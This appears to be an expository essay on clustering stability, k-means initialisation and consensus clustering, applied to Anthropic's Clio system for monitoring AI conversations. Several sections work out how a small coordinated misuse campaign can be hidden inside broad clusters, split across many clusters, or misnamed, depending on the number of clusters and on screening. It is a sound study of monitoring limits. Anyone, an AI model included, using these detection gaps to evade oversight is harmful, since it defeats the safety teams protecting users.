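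A company usually has one dataset, so its analysts have to imitate fresh samples by drawing random subsets or adding noise. Von Luxburg warns that large changes can destroy the structure the analyst is looking for, while small ones make the clusterings agree trivially. For example, two random subsets that each hold 90% of the conversations share about 90% of their contents, so their clusterings would agree fairly well whatever the data looked like. A cleaner design splits the conversations into two non-overlapping halves and clusters each half. It then extends both clusterings to all the conversations by assigning each conversation to the nearest centre in each clustering.

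A clustering algorithm can achieve zero instability on any data by ignoring its input. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) give the example of an algorithm that puts everything in one cluster in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*.

### Measuring the disagreement between two clusterings

Suppose a company clusters six requests. Requests 1 to 3 are about spreadsheets, and requests 4 to 6 are for workplace emails. Request 3 is borderline because the user wants a table of shifts to paste into an email. One run gives {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another gives {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}.

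Ben-David and colleagues use the pair-counting distance, which is the share of pairs that one clustering puts together and the other keeps apart. Six requests make 15 pairs. Moving request 3 separates it from requests 1 and 2 and joins it to requests 4, 5 and 6. Five pairs change, so the distance is 5/15, or 0.33.

The minimal matching distance counts items instead of pairs. It matches the clusters of one run to those of the other so that as many items as possible agree, then takes the share of items that still differ. Here only request 3 differs, so the distance is 1/6, or about 0.17. Von Luxburg prefers this measure for theory because it resembles the error rate of a classifier.

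The adjusted Rand index measures agreement, so higher is better. Let a be the number of pairs that are together in both clusterings, p and q the numbers together in the first and in the second, and N the number of all pairs:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{a-pq/N}{\tfrac12(p+q)-pq/N}$$

The term pq/N is the number of pairs expected to be together in both clusterings by chance, given the cluster sizes. In the example, a is 4, p is 6, q is 7 and N is 15, so pq/N is 2.8 and the index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32.

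One borderline request can produce a matching distance that looks small and an adjusted Rand index that looks poor for the same two clusterings. A report that two clusterings "agree well" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the measure.

The correction for chance matters most when there are many clusters. Suppose two clusterings independently divide the data at random into 1,000 equal clusters each. Both put almost every pair of items in different clusters, so the pair-counting distance is only about 0.002. An analyst could take this for near-perfect agreement, although the adjusted Rand index would be about zero. Clio can make many thousands of clusters, so uncorrected pair counts would be close to useless for judging its clusterings.

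### With enough data, the best clustering is stable for any k

Ben-David and colleagues analyse an idealised algorithm that always finds the clustering with the best objective value on its sample. (Real k-means may instead stop at a local optimum.) They also assume that, as the sample grows, the objective value of the algorithm's clustering comes close to the best possible on the whole source. Idealised k-means meets this condition on bounded data.

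Their theorem applies to any data source with a unique best clustering, meaning that any clustering that scores nearly as well as the best one is also nearly identical to it. For such a source, instability falls to zero as the sample grows.

The proof is short. Call the best clustering C*, and choose a small distance η.

1. Because C* is unique, there is some ε such that any clustering whose value is within ε of the best lies within distance η of C*.
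2. On a large enough sample, the algorithm comes within ε of the best value with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The distance between two samples' clusterings is at most the sum of their distances from C*. Each of those averages at most η + δ, so the instability is at most 2(η + δ).

With a large enough sample, η and δ can be arbitrarily small. The proof does not depend on the value of k or assume that the data has groups.

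A second theorem shows that instability stays above zero, however large the sample, if the source has a symmetry that turns every best clustering into a different one. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that having several distinct best clusterings always causes instability, even without such a symmetry, and von Luxburg's overview lists this as proved for k-means.

The square of four groups had this kind of symmetry. If the square is made slightly longer in one direction, one way of halving it becomes better, and with enough data the algorithm will choose it every time. Similarly, if one group is slightly larger than the others, the algorithm will always split that group when asked for five clusters. Real data is rarely perfectly symmetrical, so the theorem implies that an ideal k-means run on a large sample is stable for almost any k.

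Two partitions with equal objective values can give a safety team different lists of topics. This matters because the team reads the clusters themselves. Such ambiguity does no harm in ordinary classification, where someone who wants accurate predictions can use either of two equally accurate classifiers without examining how they work.

### Two examples on a line

Take points spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. There are no gaps, no dense spots and no groups. If k is 2 and the boundary is at t, the mean squared distance to the nearest centre is

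$$\frac{t^3+(1-t)^3}{12}$$

At t = 0.5 this is 0.0208, at t = 0.6 it is 0.0233, and only the midpoint gives the minimum. For larger k, the unique best clustering cuts the interval into k equal pieces. By Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, the idealised k-means is therefore stable for every k.

The five evenly spaced points in the opening section seem to contradict this only because there are so few of them. K-means can put the middle point on either side, and the two results differ on four of the ten pairs. With 1,001 evenly spaced points, the same tie affects only 0.2% of pairs, so the two results agree almost completely even though the points still form no groups.

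The data in Ben-David and colleagues' second example do form two clear groups, with half the points spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the other half spread evenly from 12 to 16. If the analyst asks for three clusters, k-means has to split one of the groups, and splitting either one is equally good. The centres are therefore either 2, 13 and 15 or 1, 3 and 14.

These two solutions differ only on pairs of points in the same interval. Two random points both fall in the first interval a quarter of the time, and half of those pairs lie on opposite sides of its midpoint. That contributes 1/8, and the second interval contributes another 1/8, so the pair-counting distance between the solutions is 1/4. Clustering two large samples gives different solutions half the time, so the limiting instability is 1/8.

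If the first interval instead holds 49% of the points and the second 51%, cutting the second gives a mean squared distance of 0.823 and cutting the first gives 0.843. This breaks the tie, so the instability disappears as the sample grows. The nearer the two options are to a tie, the more data this takes. Here, cutting the wrong interval would still give the lower distance in about 45% of samples of 100 points, about 10% of samples of 10,000, and almost no samples of 100,000.

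In both versions, three is the wrong number of clusters. The test detects the mistake when the weights are exactly equal but not when they differ by two percentage points.

### How fast the disagreement shrinks

These results seemed to conflict with practice, where analysts had found stability useful. Shamir and Tishby (2007) offered an explanation in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples*. As the sample grows, instability may fall to zero for every number of clusters k, but it can fall much more slowly for some values of k than for others, and the ratio between their levels of instability can persist however large the sample becomes.

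The even interval shows why the clusterings converge at this speed. With k = 2, the boundary lies halfway between two centres, each of which is a mean. The error of a mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the error of the boundary does too. The boundaries from two independent samples differ by about 0.33/√n on average. Because the points are evenly spread, this is also the share of points that change sides, which is 3.3% with 100 points, 0.33% with 10,000 and 0.03% with a million.

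For the two separate intervals, again with k = 2, the boundary falls near 8, in the middle of the gap. It moves a little from sample to sample, but no points are nearby, so none change clusters.

With a million points, the instability is 0.03% for a boundary that runs through data and zero for one that runs through a gap, and most analysts would treat both as perfect. Multiplying by √n gives 0.33 and zero at any sample size, which keeps the difference visible.

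Shamir and Tishby prove a similar result for three bell-shaped groups on a line, one with two-thirds of the points and the other two with a sixth each. When neighbouring groups are eight standard deviations apart, their bounds imply that in large samples, splitting the data into three clusters is at least 50 times more stable than splitting it into two and about 1,000 times more stable than splitting it into four. In their simulations, with up to about four million points, the test did not fail more often as the samples grew.

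In *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering*, Shamir and Tishby (2008) extended the analysis to a broad class of distributions in any number of dimensions. They proved that the rescaled distance between two clusterings converges to a fixed distribution that depends on k, and they calculated its exact average. The average depends on how densely the points lie along the boundaries, how sharply the objective worsens when the centres move, and how large and spread out the clusters are. The average is zero if no points lie along the boundaries.

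They also bounded how often the comparison goes wrong. If one value of k has 100 times the rescaled instability of another, the probability that a single test on a very large sample ranks them in the wrong order is at most about 14%. In *On the Reliability of Clustering Stability in the Large Sample Regime*, the same two researchers gave general conditions for such results and applied them to several other families of clustering methods.

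Rescaling makes it possible to compare stability across values of k, but the most stable k may not match real groups in the data. Shamir and Tishby say that their result concerns finding the most stable model, not whether that model is good. Instability also tends to rise with k, because more clusters have more boundaries, so small values of k have an advantage. Even on data without groups, some value of k will usually be the most stable, so researchers often compare the score with scores from artificial data that has no groups. In a footnote to *Clustering is Easy When ....What?* (2015), Ben-David still called the conclusions of the theory on choosing k by stability "mainly negative".

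### What instability says about the boundaries

Von Luxburg draws a more useful lesson from the same theory, which is that high instability points to boundaries in dense regions. Let B be the boundaries that unlimited data would give. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the boundaries from a sample lie within a distance w of B. Points farther than w from B then keep their cluster, and

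$$\mathrm{Instab}(k,n)\le 2\delta+P(\text{a point lies within } w \text{ of } B)$$

If instability is high even though the boundaries barely move, many points must lie close to them. In the six-request example, a company might cluster two halves of its data separately and find that the boundary between spreadsheets and workplace emails shifts slightly, moving many conversations from one topic to the other. The company should then be wary of publishing a percentage for either topic, because so many conversations lie near the boundary.

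Low instability does not, in general, imply that cluster boundaries lie in sparse regions. Theorists have constructed data in which sampling error moves the centres parallel to the boundary, so the boundary hardly moves even though it runs through a dense region. Von Luxburg considers these examples artificial and believes that, in practice, low instability does tend to indicate boundaries in sparse regions.

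That may be right for rescaled instability, but the even interval is a simple counterexample for the ordinary kind. With a million points, its instability is tiny, yet the points are as dense at the boundary as everywhere else. Whether instability is low has to be judged relative to the number of points and clusters, and an agreement score reported without both is hard to interpret.

### When stability does detect too many clusters

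Checking stability can show that k is too large, under fairly strict assumptions. The data must consist of well-separated groups, each compact enough for one centre to represent it, and the algorithm must find the best clustering. If k exceeds the number of groups, some boundary has to cut through a group, where points are dense, so the clustering tends to be unstable. If k is correct, the boundaries run through the gaps between groups and the clustering is stable.

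If k is too small, the algorithm usually merges whole groups, so the boundaries still run through gaps. The clustering is then also stable, except for ties such as the one in the square. Therefore, even in this favourable setting, a stable result suggests only that k is not too large.

Less has been proved about k-means as people usually run it, with random starting centres. Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, studied two well-separated bell-shaped groups on a line. The algorithm reliably finds both groups when k = 2. When k = 3, it splits one group in about half of runs and the other group in the rest, which is the instability that the test is meant to detect. Both results require a starting procedure that puts at least one centre in each group.

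When k is too small, it is hard to predict whether k-means will give stable results in practice. Von Luxburg describes an example with three groups of equal size, which k-means merged into two clusters in nearly the same way every time. When one group was enlarged to 60% of the data and the groups' positions stayed the same, the results became unstable. Two was the wrong number of clusters in both cases.

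All these guarantees assume that the data has well-separated groups, so using stability to find out whether groups exist is circular.

### How isolated a group has to be

Work published in 2026 leaves the 2006 theorem standing and asks how much separation makes a clustering trustworthy. Li and Cao (2026), in *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering*, compare the size of groups with the distance between them. Let D be the largest distance from any point to the centre of its group, and Δ the smallest distance between two centres. The margin is γ = Δ − 2D, which is the width of the gap between groups. For k-means, their condition number is

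$$\kappa=\left(\frac{D}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

If a clustering's objective value is close to the best possible, the share of points in the wrong group is provably at most κ times the relative shortfall, up to a constant. This holds whichever algorithm produced the clustering.

For the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, D is 2, Δ is 12 and γ is 8, so κ is 1/16. A clustering within 1% of the best value can misplace only a tiny share of the points. For the two halves of the even interval, D is 0.25 and Δ is 0.5, so γ is zero, κ is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. This is consistent with the 2006 result that the best clustering of the even interval is repeatable, because Li and Cao consider all the nearly best clusterings, which is closer to what real software returns.

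Most data lies between these extremes. Li and Cao show that a point a distance s inside the edge of its group has a margin of γ + 2s, so mistakes concentrate near the edges, and the cores can still be exactly right. Li and Cao also suggest treating it as a warning sign when repeated runs reach similar objective values but give very different partitions, because the data then probably doesn't determine the partition.

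Small groups need more isolation. Li and Cao consider two groups, with k = 2, and ask when k-means is guaranteed to prefer the true division to every other. If c is the share of points in the smaller group, a sufficient condition is

$$\frac{\Delta}{D}>2+\frac{2}{\sqrt{c}}$$

For k-means to separate two groups of equal size, their centres must be about 4.8 radii apart. The distance rises to 22 radii if the smaller group holds 1% of the points, and to 65 if it holds 0.1%. K-means minimises the sum of squared distances over all points, and splitting the large group may reduce that sum more than giving a few distant points their own centre. A safety team using k-means could therefore miss rare misuse even when it differs clearly from ordinary use, although the exact figures apply to two clusters, not thousands.

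Sabit and Anjum (2026) examine a simpler case in *Stability of Partitions Induced by Nearest-Center Assignment Under Perturbations*, where the centres stay fixed and only the points move. A point's margin is its distance to the second-nearest centre minus its distance to the nearest. The point cannot change clusters unless it moves by at least half that margin. For example, if an embedded summary lies 0.3 from its own centre and 0.9 from the next, its margin is 0.6, so a rewording that moves it by less than 0.3 leaves it in the same cluster. A summary very close to a boundary has almost no margin, so even a slight rewording can move it into another cluster.

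A clustering can be stable across samples from one month and still become unsuitable when usage changes. In *How Much Distribution Shift Can a Clustering Withstand?*, Bayati, Salapaka and Talebi (2026) calculate how far a population must move before a cluster becomes too spread out for one centre, or before several clusters come close enough to share one. The answer depends on the level of detail the analyst sets. In one of their examples, two clusterings of the same population have the same mean squared distance, but when the points can move only horizontally, one withstands a shift more than three times as large before a cluster needs splitting. An analyst could not detect that difference from the k-means objective or by comparing two samples from the same month.

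### Conversations as a continuum

Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuous manifold in passing, without presenting this as a measured result. If they are right, Clio's data has no margin between neighbouring topics, and the favourable results about stability require one. A boundary that appears in every sample may then only mark the midpoint of an evenly filled range.

Such a boundary can still be useful. A polling company that sorts people into ages 18 to 34 and 35 to 54 can follow both shares over time because it draws the line in the same place every year, even though people don't become a different kind of person at 35. In the same way, a repeatable boundary between "spreadsheet formulas" and "workplace emails" would let Anthropic track the two shares from month to month, but it would not be evidence that these are separate kinds of use.

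The habit of treating stable clusters as real comes partly from biology. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025), a paper on clustering short texts, notes that stable clusters in biological data are likely to correspond to reproducible phenomena such as distinct cell types. Biologists can often check a cluster against what they already know about cell types and their functions. But interpreting clusters of texts, according to the paper, relies heavily on human judgement. A stable cluster of conversations has no comparable outside check unless somebody reads the conversations.

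Clio's fine clusters may not even be repeatable. The 2006 theorem assumes that the number of clusters, k, stays fixed as the sample grows, but Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the dataset. Tamkin and colleagues' cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster. At that ratio, ten times as much data would mean ten times as many clusters, and each centre would still be the mean of about 100 summaries, so there is no obvious reason why the boundaries would become steadier as the data grew. This would help explain why, as Anthropic warns, two runs on the same data produce different clusterings.

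However, a continuum can have dense spots, and in theory these should form more stable clusters. Suppose 2,000 accounts send Claude almost the same request for a search-engine article, in wording that hardly any other user comes close to. The summaries of these requests form a tight group with empty space around it. Each summary has a large margin, so moving the boundary slightly within that space doesn't change which cluster the summary belongs to. The group should therefore stay together when the analyst draws a new sample, changes the seed or adjusts k moderately. It should also survive a change of embedding model better than an ordinary topic would, since any reasonable model places near-identical sentences close together.

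These researchers did not test this inference from the theory. Their theorems are about points at known distances, and none of the researchers measured how isolated real groups of conversations are.

The 2,000 requests could also stay together without having a cluster of their own. With a small k, they might share a cluster with ordinary marketing work, and the cluster's name might not mention them. If the accounts advertise different products, asking the summarising model for the topic could scatter the requests across different clusters.

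Even a cluster that survives every such change shows only that many people or accounts wrote nearly the same thing. They might be a spam network or students with the same homework sheet. The clusters could look alike in both cases, so someone would have to examine the accounts to tell which it was.

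## Random starting points and repeated runs

Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is about an ideal algorithm that always finds the best clustering. In practice, k-means can produce a worse one, depending on its starting centres, and the result can be far from the best even when the data has obvious groups.

### How k-means gets stuck

Suppose the data form three tight groups of equal size, at 0, 10 and 20 on a line, and k = 3. The correct clustering has one centre in each group, and the mean squared distance from points to their nearest centre is almost zero.

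Now suppose two centres have settled inside the left group and the third at 15. The points at 10 are 5 away from the third centre and 10 away from the other two, so they stay with the third, as do the points at 20. The third centre is already at the mean of its points, so neither step of the algorithm changes anything and the program stops. Two-thirds of the points are 5 from their centre and the rest are almost on theirs, so the mean squared distance is about 2/3 × 25, or 16.7. The best clustering with only two centres has about the same mean squared distance.

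The bad result is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it even though a better result exists elsewhere. It is easy to reach. If the starting centres are three random data points, they can fall among the groups in 27 equally likely ways, and at least 8 of these lead to the bad result or its mirror image.

Qian, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means*, prove that when the groups are equally large and far enough apart, nearly all bad local optima have several centres in one group and a single centre between several others. They count this as good news because the remaining groups come out right. I find it less reassuring for a safety team, because a centre could sit between marketing emails and phishing emails. The two would then share a cluster, while some harmless topic would appear twice under similar names.

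### Where the starting centres fall

Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg explain the outcome by counting how many starting centres fall in each true group. If the groups are far apart and each contains at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the groups where they began, so the number that start in each group determines the final clustering.

The proof covers the two bell-shaped groups described earlier and assumes unlimited data. For k = 2, for example, the result holds if the groups are 7 standard deviations apart, the smaller group has 20% of the data, and each centre starts within 2.5 standard deviations of its group's middle. In the example for k = 3, the groups are 14.5 standard deviations apart. For more groups and dimensions, the result is a conjecture supported by simulations.

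With the groups at 0, 10 and 20 and k = 3, every run that starts with a centre in each group gives the same clusters. When k = 4, the extra centre can start in any of the three groups, and k-means splits that group, so different seeds split different groups.

When k = 2, at least one group has no starting centre, and centres can move between groups. Suppose the right-hand group lies at 21 instead of 20, with the others still at 0 and 10. The best clustering now joins the groups at 0 and 10, and an ideal algorithm would always find it. But k-means can also stop after joining the groups at 10 and 21, so its result still varies with the seed. If there are instead four groups, at 0, 1, 20 and 21, k = 2 is also too small, but k-means finds the same two pairs from any start.

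The theory is of little use when k is far too large. Some starting centres will then be outliers, and Bubeck and colleagues call the algorithm's behaviour "rather unpredictable". If k is close to the number of points, the clusterings agree again, but only because almost every point has its own cluster. Clio has about 100 conversations per cluster, so it may well have many more centres than there are natural groups in its data, if there are any.

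### Better starts and restarts

Random data points rarely cover all the groups. With ten equal groups, ten random points include one from each group only about once in 2,800 attempts.

K-means++ is a popular way of choosing better starting centres. It picks the first centre at random from the data, then picks each later one at random with a point's chance proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre so far. If the first centre in the example falls at 0, the points at 20 are four times as likely as those at 10 to supply the second, because their squared distances are 400 and 100. The other points at 0 have almost no chance. The third centre then almost certainly comes from the group that still lacks one.

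Makarychev, Reddy and Shan (2020), in *Improved Guarantees for k-means++ and k-means++ Parallel*, prove that, averaged over the random choices, the sum of squared distances after k-means++ is at most

$$5(\ln k+2)$$

times the smallest possible sum. The ordinary k-means steps that follow can only reduce it. For k = 1,000 the factor is about 45, a weak guarantee, although the method usually does much better. A few extra centres help. If the program picks 5% more than k, their bound is about 29 times the best sum for k centres, however large k is.

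The version in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, tries several candidates for each new centre and keeps the one that reduces the sum most. Grunau, Özüdoğru and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Nearly Tight Analysis of Greedy k-means++* that this makes the worst case worse, with a possible error that grows roughly with the cube of ln k.

Another remedy is to restart k-means several times and keep the result with the smallest mean squared distance. In the three-group example, at least 13 of the 27 possible starts lead to the right answer, so ten restarts would all fail less than 0.2% of the time. The odds are worse with many groups, and no fixed number of restarts guarantees the best result. Still, Fränti and Sieranoja (2019) found in *How much can k-means be improved by using better initialization and repeats?* that both remedies improve k-means significantly.

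K-means++ and restarts help avoid clusterings with a large mean squared distance, but clusterings with the same mean squared distance can still group conversations differently. The five evenly spaced points in the opening section had two different clusterings with exactly the same mean squared distance. If conversations form a continuum, many different partitions may be almost equally good, and the best of fifty restarts may be only negligibly better than the second best.

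### How much the seed changes real results

Most published measurements of agreement between runs come from texts other than chatbot conversations. The library-science study found an average adjusted Rand index of 0.73 between UMAP seeds, and *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a more stable method, reports about 0.72 between runs of standard topic pipelines.

Replacing k-means with a language model doesn't remove the variation. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) uses a team of language-model agents to propose and refine the categories. Over three seeds, the number of categories for a set of Stack Exchange posts averaged 119, with a standard deviation of 20. Agreement with the reference labels varied little (an index of 0.448, with a standard deviation of 0.022). Runs can therefore match the labels about equally well and still produce quite different lists of topics.

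On CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, agreement with the labels varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.229. Leaving out the requests that fit none of the intended categories cut this to 0.014. So most of the instability came from how each run handled those requests, which are where a safety team would look for unfamiliar misuse.

Results from older topic models also depend on the random seed. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) used it to find 18 topics in Reddit discussions of AI in education, then reran it with five more seeds. Matched topics had an average word overlap of about 0.34, roughly the overlap between two ten-word lists that share five words. The three numbers of topics tested still ranked in the same order on the usual quality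 score, so the score did not reveal that the topics had changed. The paper tells readers to treat its topic labels as specific to seed 42.

Using more topics can reduce the variation between runs. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) also varied LDA's random seed, and among the numbers of topics it tested, the seed affected the results most with 5 and least with 200.

These studies compare runs with one another or with human labels. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, generated documents from ten known topics, so they could compare runs with the true topics. They made 50 collections of 1,000 documents for each of five kinds of topic and ran LDA 50 times on every collection. LDA's topics generally resembled those from its other runs more than they resembled the true ones. The exception was topics that had no words in common, where LDA recovered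 each topic's ten leading words very well but was less accurate on the full word probabilities.

This is direct evidence that agreement between seeds doesn't prove the topics are right. Agreement can still be useful, though. In most of the tests, the repeatability scores showed some signal near the true number of topics, and the signal was clearest when the topics were well separated.

### Different seeds, different samples

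An analyst can rerun the clustering on the same data with different random seeds to measure how much the result depends on the starting centres. Keeping the starting centres fixed and changing the sample measures how much the result depends on which conversations were sampled.

Bubeck and colleagues compared two tests, varying the sample alone and varying the starting centres, in simulations with 100 points. With four equal, well-separated groups, both tests found the right number of clusters. When the groups differed in size, or when there were ten groups in ten dimensions, varying the sample alone failed, but varying the starting centres still worked. The researchers were surprised that restarting k-means 50 times and keeping the best result made little difference to the scores.

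*Moving Past Single Metrics* ran similar tests on 30,000 Twitter biographies, with up to 20 clusters. The researchers tried 100 seeds, 100 random subsets of the biographies and 100 random subsets of the embedding's dimensions, with each subset keeping 80% of the original. Agreement stayed high in all three tests, and no number of clusters looked clearly unsuitable. They conclude that the algorithm finds intrinsic groups. I don't think the tests support that, because large samples can give stable clusters for almost any number of clusters even when the data has no groups, and much of the agreement in the subset tests comes from overlapping data.

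Many analysts deal with seed variation by fixing the seed, so that anyone with the same data and software can get the same clusters. This makes the result reproducible but doesn't make it reliable, because other seeds would still give different clusters, which nobody sees when only one seed is run.

A fixed seed does not keep the starting centres the same from month to month. In effect, it makes the program start from, say, the 17th and 4,031st conversations in the file. New data puts different conversations in those positions, and even sorting the same file differently can change the start. An analyst who wants the same start in May as in April has to save April's centres. The k-means seed also does not control the randomness in the language models that write the summaries and name the clusters.

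### Counting how often two conversations fall together

An analyst can combine many runs instead of picking one. Consensus clustering repeats the clustering with different seeds or subsets of the data. For each pair of items, it records the share of runs that put them in the same cluster, counting only runs that include both. The table of these shares is called the co-assignment matrix, or consensus matrix.

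Of the six requests in the previous section, requests 1 to 3 are about spreadsheets and requests 4 to 6 are about emails. Suppose that six of ten runs put request 3, which is borderline, with the other spreadsheet requests and four put it with the email requests.

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
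| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The blocks of ones are the cores of the two clusters, {1, 2} and {4, 5, 6}, and request 3 is on the border between them. A single run would put spreadsheets at either 33% or 50% of requests, and the matrix shows that the whole difference comes from request 3. *Merged consensus clustering to assess and improve class discovery with microarray data* (Simpson, Armstrong and Jarman, 2010) uses such results to rank the members of each cluster by how firmly they belong. A reviewer could use the ranking to read a few conversations from the core and a few from the border.

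Analysts usually get a single partition by clustering the matrix itself, treating pairs of items that often land in the same cluster as close. This means choosing another algorithm and another number of clusters. I'd keep the matrix even when a chart needs one final partition, because the partition doesn't show which items sit on the border between clusters.

The method also takes a lot of computation because it tracks every pair of conversations, and a set of 100,000 has about five billion pairs. *Fast and interpretable consensus clustering via minipatch learning* reduces the computation by clustering many tiny subsets of the data. A company could also cluster everything but track only the pairs among a random 1,000 conversations, which number about half a million.

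### Crisp matrices from data without groups

A consensus matrix can look convincing even when the data has no groups. With 10,000 points on the even interval from the previous section and k = 2, hardly any point more than 0.01 from the midpoint changes sides between runs. The matrix therefore has two clean blocks of ones, which a reader would naturally take for two real groups.

*M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) tested a common summary of the matrix, the share of pairs that are grouped together in some runs but not in others. A low share is supposed to indicate a good clustering. On artificial data with a single group, the share kept falling as the number of clusters rose, so this measure favoured ten clusters, the most they tried.

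Part of the reason is that chance agreement inflates uncorrected pair counts when there are many clusters. Pairs that are separated in every run count as consistent, and if items were assigned at random to 1,000 clusters, nearly every pair would be separated in every run. For a system the size of Clio, it makes more sense to measure how often pairs that share a cluster in one run also share one in other runs. With 1,000 clusters, random assignment would score about 0.001.

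John and colleagues' remedy is to run the same procedure on artificial data that has no groups and check whether the real data gives a more stable matrix. They reanalysed seven published medical datasets, and five passed this test. The other two, one on lupus and one on breast cancer, showed no significant evidence of more than one group, although the original researchers had reported seven subtypes in each.

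Consensus over seeds also can't expose a problem that every run shares. If the summariser left the baker's email out of her summary, a thousand runs would still group her with the spreadsheets. Simpson and colleagues' software can combine results from different clustering algorithms, and a company could also combine runs with different embedding models and summary prompts. The matrix would probably look much less tidy, but the groups that stayed together would have done so despite changes to the choices most likely to create an artefact.

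## The number of clusters and the smallest pattern it can show

An analyst who reruns k-means a thousand times with different seeds normally keeps the same number of clusters, k, so agreement between the runs can't show that k was too small for the pattern the analyst hoped to find. When k is small, each cluster covers a broad topic, and a few hundred coordinated chats go unnoticed in it. A large k can split one behaviour across dozens of clusters that all look minor.

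### A campaign of 500 chats

Suppose a company's users have 100 million conversations with its AI in a month, and 500 of those conversations belong to a campaign in which a group of accounts asks the AI to invent complaints about a rival firm. The company clusters a random sample of one million conversations. On average, such a sample would contain five from the campaign, but about 4% of samples would contain one or none.

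With k = 10,000, the average cluster holds 100 conversations. If all five chats land in a cluster of that size, they make up 5% of it, and the other 95 may be ordinary complaints to shops. Clio's naming model receives 50 summaries from a cluster, so on average 2.5 would come from the campaign. The model is prompted to choose a name that fits most of the summaries, not just one or two, so the name would probably be something like "Write complaint letters to companies", which gives an analyst no reason to look further.

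To see what matters here, let N be the number of conversations in all traffic, M the number in the campaign and n the number in the sample. The sample contains Mn/N campaign chats on average, and the average cluster holds n/k conversations. If the campaign stays together in a cluster of average size, its share of that cluster is

$$\frac{Mn/N}{n/k}=\frac{Mk}{N}$$

The sample size cancels out, and the share depends on k. For the sample of one million, the numbers are as follows.

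| k | Conversations in the average cluster | Campaign's share of its cluster | Campaign summaries shown to the naming model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.025 of 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.25 of 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5% | 2.5 of 50 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 50% | 5 of 10 |

Only with 100,000 clusters is the name likely to mention the campaign, and then the analyst has 100,000 names to search.

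A larger sample doesn't help unless k grows with it. Ten million conversations would include about 50 of the campaign's chats, but with k still at 10,000, they would still make up only 5% of a cluster of 1,000. At 100 conversations per cluster, the ratio in Clio's cost estimate, the ten million would form 100,000 clusters, and the campaign could make up half of one. A sample can also be too small for any k to help, since a sample of 100,000 would contain none of the campaign's chats about 60% of the time.

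Real clusters vary in size, and a tight group can sometimes get its own centre if that centre would reduce the total squared distance between summaries and their centres by enough. If an average member of a cluster has a squared distance of 1 from its centre, and the five campaign summaries are almost identical and about as far out as an average member, giving them their own centre reduces the total by about 5. Using that centre to split an ordinary cluster of 100 summaries reduces the total more, provided the split cuts that cluster's squared distance by over 5%. If the campaign summaries lie twice as far out, their own centre reduces the total by about 20, so they are much more likely to get one.

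Tamkin and colleagues report finding abuse on a larger scale. The search-engine spam formed a large cluster, and so did a network of accounts that used one complex prompt for sexual role-play. A third group, which resold access to Claude, produced heavy traffic from a few accounts. These cases are good evidence that Clio can expose big operations, but little evidence of whether it can expose a campaign of 500 chats.

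### One behaviour in forty clusters

Suppose that 4,000 conversations in the sample of one million ask for fake product reviews. With k = 250, they could fill one cluster of average size, and the company would see that fake reviews make up 0.4% of use. With k = 10,000, they would fill about forty clusters, perhaps split by what is reviewed, such as restaurants, hotels or phone cases. Each cluster would hold 0.01% of conversations, and an analyst who sorts clusters by size would find them far down the list.

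The cluster names could make the connection harder to see. Clio's naming model has to name each cluster by what distinguishes it from its neighbours. If the neighbouring clusters are also full of fake reviews, the distinguishing feature is the product being reviewed, so the model might name a cluster "Write restaurant reviews" and leave out that the reviews are fake.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that several Clio clusters may describe the same behaviour. The hierarchy can regroup them, but only if Claude assigns all forty clusters to the same parent. It might reasonably put the restaurant reviews under hospitality and the phone-case reviews under online retail. In research runs, Clio removes any cluster below the minimum size for privacy before anyone can add it to the total.

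An analyst looking for small campaigns therefore needs a large k, while one who wants the overall share of fake reviews needs a smaller k or a classifier. Running the same data at several values of k takes little extra compute, because the summaries, which take the most compute, can be reused.

### Clustering only suspicious conversations

A company can also make a small campaign easier to see by removing ordinary traffic before clustering. Clio has a screener for this, a small model that answers a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Suppose the screener passes 80% of the campaign and 1% of everything else.

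If the company screens all 100 million conversations, about a million ordinary ones and 400 from the campaign remain. With k = 10,000, the average cluster still holds about 100 conversations, so the campaign is now large enough to fill four clusters. Screening them all with the small model would cost roughly $32,500 at the prices and conversation lengths in Clio's 2024 cost estimate.

Screening only the random sample of one million takes much less compute, but it cannot add campaign chats that the sample missed. After screening, about four campaign chats remain among 10,000 ordinary conversations. The analyst then needs fewer clusters. With k = 1,000, the average cluster holds ten conversations, and the campaign can make up 40% of one. Without screening, the same share would require 80,000 clusters.

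This depends on the screening question. If the campaign's chats look harmless and pass the screener no more often than ordinary ones, screening the full traffic leaves five of them among a million, the same as in the random sample. Someone also has to write the question in advance, so screening shares some of the weakness of classifiers. A question as broad as Anthropic's election one limits this problem. The cluster percentages also describe only the screened traffic. If the screener passes 1% of all conversations, a cluster with 4% of those holds about 0.04% of the total.

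### Should k be secret?

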